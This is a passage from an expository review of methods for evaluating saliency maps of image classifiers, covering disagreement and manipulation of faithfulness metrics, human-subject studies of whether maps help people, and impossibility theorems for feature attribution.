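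They also looked for evidence that the damaged images were off-distribution. They passed 100 gradually blackened photographs through the network and compared its internal responses with those to 500 intact photographs, using UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data into a two-dimensional picture. When 40% of the image was black, the responses were already far from the intact group. Responses to blurred images also moved away, though apparently less far. UMAP can distort distances, so this illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size.

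### Disagreement between the maps

Users of saliency maps often find that explanations disagree, even before they choose a metric. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper turns their descriptions into formal measures of disagreement and suggests that better metrics could help people decide which explanation to trust.

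Existing metrics often can't determine which saliency method is best. In an example from Hedström and colleagues, one removal metric ranked the plain gradient first of three methods, while another ranked it last for the same network.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that its explanations agree more. Developers may find such a network easier to work with, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two copies of an edge map agree perfectly. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because integrated gradients from two baselines gave different but exact maps of the four-pixel model.

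### Choosing the settings that make a method win

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) shows that a researcher can often choose which method scores best by changing a metric's settings. The table gives the paper's scores for three methods on MNIST. Lower scores are better. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by switching groups of pixels on and off.

| Method | Pixels replaced by noise | Pixels replaced by a blur |
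|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| "Saliency", a gradient map | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blur. Both replacements are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to question either choice.

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Let F be the metric's score, oriented so that higher is better, and let a be a setting that must come from a list of accepted values. In intra-manipulation, the researcher picks the a that gives the best F for one favoured method. In inter-manipulation, the researcher maximises

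F(favoured method; a) − Σ F(each other method; a)

so a setting can help by harming the competitors. In the MNIST example, switching from noise to blur does both, improving LRP's score by 5.88 and worsening the other two by 2.73 and 0.93.

Removal metrics are especially easy to manipulate because the researcher chooses how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, whether to summarise the curve by its area or by a correlation, and whether to rescale the maps first. Three accepted options for each choice would give 81 versions of the metric. Metrics that check whether a map falls on an object usually have one setting or none.

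Some comparisons are less fragile. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the trends in their removal tests stayed the same whether they used black, blurred or noisy replacements.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods across many settings instead of one. Its simplest form averages each method's ranks, which for the two columns above gives 1.5 for the gradient map, 2 for LRP and 2.5 for Kernel SHAP. This makes it harder for a method to win because of one lucky setting, but the researcher still chooses the settings. If they were noise and three kinds of blur that all gave the same ranking, LRP would win with 1.5 against 1.75 for the gradient map. The remedy works best if researchers agree on the settings before anyone sees the results.

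### What the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between metrics is not a defect in them. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations, the metrics prefer opposite explanations. Their appendix gives an example with four on/off features. The class score is 20 with all four on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers it by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 5 for 1 and 4, and 6 for 3 and 4.

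They score three maps on infidelity, sufficiency (the drop when only the map's top two features stay on) and comprehensiveness (the drop when those two are switched off).

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
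| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one metric. The first map perfectly predicts the effect of switching off any single feature, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect without the others. All nine scores are exact and nothing in the example is noisy or off-distribution, so the metrics disagree because they measure different things.

To show where metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write the faithfulness of an explanation e of input x as

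Faith(e) = A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here s is the class score, ν selects the altered inputs ω to compare with x, ℓ determines what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and A combines the results. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, including the five below, and prove that each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Altered inputs (ν) | What counts in favour (ℓ) | Combination (A) |
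|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random disturbances | predicted change is close to the actual change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | paired values of the drop in score and the set's total saliency | correlation |
| AOPC | top-ranked features replaced | large drop in score | average |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored | high score | average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | all but the top-ranked features disturbed | small change in score | average |

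Tests that change the network, such as ROAR, don't fit this form.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the metrics disagree. People might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might fill in a shared but incomplete idea differently, or they might measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason fits best. All eight metrics treat an explanation as faithful if it is true of the model's behaviour, but a saliency map doesn't specify how to interpret it. A user could read it as a prediction of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter.

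On this view, the purpose of the explanation should determine the metric. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to people who are refused credit, stating the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the notice is meant to help people improve their applications or find errors, this counts against ranking the reasons by Shapley values.

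Elisha and colleagues make a similar point about images. A user may want to know why a network answered "husky", or why it answered "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Suppose that removing either of two regions lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.6 to 0.2. Removing the first also lowers the probability of "shih-tzu" from 0.3 to 0.1, while removing the second raises it to 0.7. A deletion test gives both regions the same score, although only the second distinguishes the breeds. One metric that Elisha and colleagues propose subtracts the probability of "husky" from that of "shih-tzu" as the program removes pixels, giving −0.1 for the first region and 0.5 for the second.

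This argument explains why infidelity and deletion can rank maps differently even on a linear model, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. Replacing a pixel with noise or with a blur usually has the same purpose, to remove the pixel's information. Unless the user cares about noise or blur in particular, a change in ranking between them is a measurement error. Tomsett and colleagues give an idea of its size. When they changed only the replacement colours in the most-relevant-first AOPC, they got correlations between 0.57 and 0.77 across the five kinds of map, where a metric unaffected by the choice would give 1. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can be either a difference in meaning or an error, depending on the setting.

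Their framework also doesn't rule out bad metrics. If the sign of AOPC is reversed, a map scores best when removing its top pixels barely affects the class score. This reversed metric satisfies all their formal conditions, so only an argument about the map's purpose can exclude it. But a researcher could choose a purpose that favours a preferred method just as easily as they could choose a favourable replacement value. Stating what the map is supposed to show before computing any scores would make both kinds of manipulation harder.

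## Whether well-scored maps help people understand a network

Saliency maps are meant for people to read, but none of the metrics described so far measures whether a map helps anyone. Some researchers have tested this by giving people maps and a task, and then checking whether the maps that help are the ones that score well. These studies measure usefulness, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, is not the same as faithfulness.

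### Deciding whether to believe the network

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge the answers of a ResNet-34 classifier. Each participant saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, while others also saw one of four aids:

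- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that gives the class the highest score
- a map from a separate network trained to find the most conspicuous object in a picture, which served as the model-blind control
- the three most similar training images with the same label

Half of the study used ImageNet photographs and the other half used photographs of 120 dog breeds. In each set of 450 images, the network classified 150 correctly, misclassified 150, and misclassified another 150 because of an adversarial attack. The table gives the participants' average accuracy (%).

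| What participants saw besides the photograph and label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and conspicuous object (model-blind) | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. On dogs, extremal perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse at judging the labels. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

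The maps look better if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a program that accepted the network's confident answers was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But the conspicuous-object map also improved accuracy, so the improvement is not evidence that people learned anything about the network. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people using this map rejected labels more often, which helped them whenever the network was wrong.

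The results were probably weak because the heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right. Similar training images at least let a person see that a bird with one colour pattern does not match the others. Eleven machine learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet images. The six who saw similar images scored 76.7%, against 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. The sample was very small, and no researcher worked without an aid.

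### Trusting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied whether explanations make people believe a network when it is wrong. It reports 19 studies, each with 50 participants, that covered four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for a bird species classifier, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

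Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The participants were clearly not very good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but no group saw predictions without maps, so the task does not show that the maps caused the trust. The study by Nguyen and colleagues had such a group, and its results support the claim. People who saw an explanation tended to accept the network's label more often, except for those who saw the conspicuous-object map. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that people's ratings of vague qualities on fine scales are unreliable.

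This objection is weaker against the other main task in HIVE. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, with the class names hidden. They had to pick the map for the correct class and also the map for the class the network predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Participants' choice | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
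|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Map of the network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants identified the network's prediction twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct species no more often than by guessing. A faithful map could well produce this result, because if the network has strong evidence for the wrong species, an accurate map of that evidence will look convincing. Such a map can help people identify the network's prediction without helping them judge whether it is correct.

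Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### Predicting the network's next answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring whether people understand the network. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the network's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. A map shown during the test could have given the answer away. A control group learned from maps of what stands out in each picture, computed without using the network.

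Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online, and their three main analyses cover 723 of them, about 30 per condition. Each analysis used a different pair of classes:

- huskies and wolves, with a network that had learned to look at the background
- two families of leaves that non-experts cannot tell apart by shape
- kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused

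The network was wrong on half of the huskies and foxes, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. The table gives the share of answers they predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Map seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| What stands out (model-blind) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
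| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the score falls, were significantly better than no map on the huskies. On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no map. No method helped with the foxes.

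This is the best evidence that maps can teach people something about a network, because the model-blind map did not have the same effect. The control group did slightly worse than the group without maps on two of the three tasks, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That result is only suggestive, because each group had about 30 people and the differences were three or four points.

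The researchers think the maps failed on the foxes because a saliency map shows which regions influenced the network but not which features of those regions mattered. A map that marks the ears of both foxes does not show whether the ears' length or colour mattered. Using a score designed to match human judgments, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. With three pairs of classes, however, anything else that made the foxes hard would produce the same pattern.

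### Whether the metrics predicted usefulness

All three studies compared their results with automatic scores, and none found a strong positive relationship. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a map falls on the object in three ways: the pointing game, intersection over union, and the share of images on which the overlap exceeds 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with participants' accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between localization scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

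These correlations probably understate the true relationship, because only a few people judged each image with each map. Suppose that, on average, 80% of people would judge an image correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points between images. If two people judge each image, the variance of the observed accuracy is 0.10, of which only 0.04 comes from real differences between images. Even a metric that perfectly predicted those differences would have a correlation of only √0.4, or about 0.63, with the observed accuracy. Correcting for this would raise an observed correlation of 0.22 to about 0.35, which is still weak.

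Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only on images that the network classified correctly. Accepting the label was always the right answer on these images, so the correlations show whether a well-placed map persuades people to accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them notice the network's mistakes.

Colin and colleagues tested deletion, which does not depend on human outlines. Across methods and datasets, they found that deletion scores were weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. The comparison includes only six methods on three networks, and deletion scores vary between networks for reasons unrelated to the maps. The result could mean that faithful maps are not the most useful ones, or that deletion does not measure faithfulness well.

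A more basic problem seems to be that any metric that ranked the methods in one fixed order would be wrong about at least one of the tasks in the table above. Grad-CAM was the most useful method on the huskies and the least useful on the foxes, while the plain gradient was the least useful on the huskies and almost the best on the leaves.

### Which faults the maps exposed

Engineers mostly want maps for finding faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether the maps changed. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs with the network's predictions and a map, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend selling the network. The table gives the median ratings the study reports for the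 plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, in that order.

| Planted fault | What happened to the maps | Median ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4, 4, 3 |
| Each class always has the same kind of background | Most marked the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| 10% of the training labels are wrong | Almost no visible change | 1, 2, 1 |
| Weights re-initialised, starting from the top layer | Little change for guided backpropagation and similar methods | Rejected |
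| Images unlike the training images | Similar appearance, but often an unrelated ranking of pixels | Rejected |

To create the background fault, the researchers pasted all birds onto skies and all dogs onto bamboo forests. The trained network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers then compared each map with the same method's map for the background alone, with the animal's area set to zero. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.78 and 0.98, versus almost zero for random noise.

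Noise is too easy a control here. An edge drawing would also score well, because the edges of the bamboo are the same with or without a dog in front of it. VarGrad scored 0.98 on the other comparison but 0.075 when the researchers compared the maps with a mask that marks the whole background equally. The maps did mark the background, but these scores do not show that they did so because the network used it.

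For the label errors, Adebayo and colleagues compared a training image's maps from two networks, one that had learned the image's correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The SSIM between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. As in the label randomization test, the maps may have been faithful to both networks, but they would not help an engineer find the mislabelled images.

The testers rejected the networks with wrong labels, re-initialised weights or unfamiliar images mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. They needed the maps only for the background fault, which left the predictions looking right. With that fault, the median rating fell from 4 to 2 for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but stayed at 3 for integrated gradients, and some testers still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues describe these testers as uncertain, which seems fair, though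 the drop suggests that the maps helped some of them.

A misleading cue is easier to detect when it is obvious, such as a bamboo forest behind every dog, and the tester knows that the network should look at the dog. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, in which the user does not know what cue to look for. They trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, one based on human concepts and one that ranks training images by influence. None was effective when the user did not know the cue, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Because blur is a property of a region, a saliency map could at best mark the background without showing that the blur mattered.

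Saliency maps also gave false alarms, sometimes highlighting the cue when the network did not rely on it. For example, a map might highlight a hospital tag only because the tag has sharp edges.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. Like related work, it compares explanations of networks with and without the cue, which can show that the explanations contain information about the cue. But most users have no clean copy of their network to compare it with, so they may not be able to use that information.

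### What a complete map leaves undetermined

Some of these failures may come from particular methods or tasks, but in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on every method that is both complete and linear. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the baseline can be a set of images whose scores are averaged. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

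A user might want to know how a network's score changes when one pixel varies within a distance δ of its current value, for instance whether brightening the pixel would raise the score or whether the pixel affects the score at all. Three one-pixel networks show why a complete map may not answer this. In each, the pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
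|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 2x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |
| C: 1 − x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

With one pixel, any method that satisfies completeness must return the score at 1 minus the score at 0, so a network's behaviour far from the image can affect the map. Integrated gradients therefore gives A and B the same value, although brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's. It gives A and C different values, although they behave identically near the image.

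The theorem generalizes this under two conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the interval in question, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible networks must include functions that follow any chosen pattern near the image and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the map to decide between two patterns, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly keeping the first pattern, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of correctly choosing the second. Then, for every rule,

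specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already scores 1. The proof uses a rising network and a falling network that, like A and B, have the same map value for the pixel. Any rule based only on the map must give the same answer for both networks, so any gain on one is offset by a loss on the other.

This is a worst-case result over all networks in the class, and the maps might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a random a, the sign of a complete and linear map is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, were sometimes much better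 on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image experiments provide little evidence about how people use saliency maps, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few users care about a single pixel. But the theorem extends to groups of pixels, so it still applies when someone asks about a region.

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, which is true for any single network. But they claim that one distance δ works for a whole class of networks, which is too strong without a limit on how sharply the networks curve. For example, the functions 0 and Mx² both have a slope of zero at x = 0, but the second changes a great deal within any fixed distance if M is large enough.

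Under the theorem, a positive value cannot be read as "brightening this pixel would raise the score", or a zero as "the network ignores this pixel", without further assumptions. The theorem does not show that the maps are wrong about how the difference in score between the image and the baseline divides among the pixels. It does explain how a map can do well on a metric and still mislead. Blackening the pixel in network B lowers the score from 1 to 0, so a deletion test would support a high value for it, but a user who wanted to know the effect of brightening it would get the wrong answer. The theorem also does not show that methods outside the family, such as Grad-CAM, are reliable.

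*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the same features differently. The result matters most to people who use a map to learn about the data, since another network with the same accuracy could lead them to a different conclusion. It matters less to someone who only wants to explain one fixed network.

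### Asking the network directly

To learn how a network behaves near an input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and watching the score. A doctor who suspects that a network uses a watermark on X-rays can vary the watermark's pixels and see whether the prediction changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the score can change, Bilodeau and colleagues can calculate how many evaluations the doctor needs. In their example, a 5% change in the watermark's ten pixels may move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect this more than 90% of the time, and would never raise a false alarm about a network that ignores those pixels. By their formula, a single pixel needs only five evaluations. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical only for a few pixels or for regions that change as a unit.

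However, the doctor has to suspect the watermark before testing for it directly. Saliency maps are attractive mainly because they might help people notice a problem nobody had thought to test for. The most relevant evidence on this, a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, is discouraging.

Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method is better for a given task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. A good test of whether maps help people find unsuspected cues would be to show them maps of some networks that rely on a hidden cue and some that don't, then count the cues they find and their false alarms. One control group would see no maps and another would see maps made without using the network, because a person who checks every conspicuous object in a picture will sometimes find the cue without learning anything from the network.
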